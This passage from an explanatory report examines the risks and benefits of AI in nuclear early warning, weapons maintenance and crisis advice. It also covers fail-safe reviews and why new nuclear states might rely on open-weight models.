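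Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to conclude that an apparent attack was not real. If AI had done that check in one minute, a leader facing a submarine missile ten minutes from impact would have had nine minutes to decide instead of about four. But governments could use the time saved to respond sooner, and newer weapons may offset this gain. AI Frontiers reports that maneuvering hypersonic missiles, which sensors detect later, could leave leaders less than ten minutes.

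Depp and Scharre think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. A state that trusts both has less reason to launch in a hurry. Lin sees the safest benefits in routine work, such as predicting when parts will fail, confirming the identity of people entering a weapons site, and continuously checking records for signs that someone with access has become unreliable. He considers a use less risky when people have time to review the output, there is a clear right answer to compare it with, and a mistake does little harm. The table applies those tests to four uses.

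| Use of AI | Time for review | Clear right answer | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which parts will fail | Days or weeks | Yes, after inspection | Wasted or late repair |
| Flagging unreliable staff | Days | Sometimes | Unfair suspension or missed danger |
| Assessing a missile warning | Minutes | Yes, but perhaps too late | Mistaken launch or no response |
| Advising on a nuclear response | Minutes | No | Unnecessary escalation or a failure to deter |

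The AI uses that could help most in a crisis are also the hardest to test. A warning system's record of correctly reporting "no attack" on ordinary nights is little evidence of how it would perform in a crisis.

### Fail-safe reviews and new nuclear states

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that cover AI. The organization warns that older reviews assumed that engineers could fully test a system and that it would then behave as designed. Neither assumption is safe for a language model that gives different answers to the same question. Reviewers would also have to examine the intelligence and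 cyber systems outside nuclear command that shape what leaders believe.

Such a review needs people who understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds that few people do, even in established nuclear powers. A new nuclear state would have fewer, and secrecy would limit whom it could consult. The reviewers' independence would also be a problem, as it was for the board that monitored India's main weapons research center.

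A new nuclear state would probably not run its crisis planning through a foreign company's servers, so it might download an open-weight model instead. Its choice of model could matter a great deal. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, ERNIE had the lowest rate of nuclear options and GLM the highest, and both are available as open-weight models. The state could at least repeat the published test cheaply on its own computers, but it would have to do so after every update, because the results apply only to the versions tested.

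The states least able to review AI may be the most tempted to rely on it. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident of their second-strike capability. He also expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. A new nuclear state with a handful of vulnerable launchers would lack both this confidence and this experience. It might hope that automated warning would make up for its lack of satellites and trained officers, although software can't replace missing sensors.

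The most useful safeguard for such a state may not require AI expertise. Lin points out that the danger of a false warning depends on the country's nuclear forces, and that a country without vulnerable silo missiles has less reason to launch before it is sure the warning is real. Storing warheads apart from missiles, as Pakistan probably does, would also keep a false alarm or bad advice from leading to a launch within minutes. But a state that fears losing its few weapons in storage may not accept the delay.
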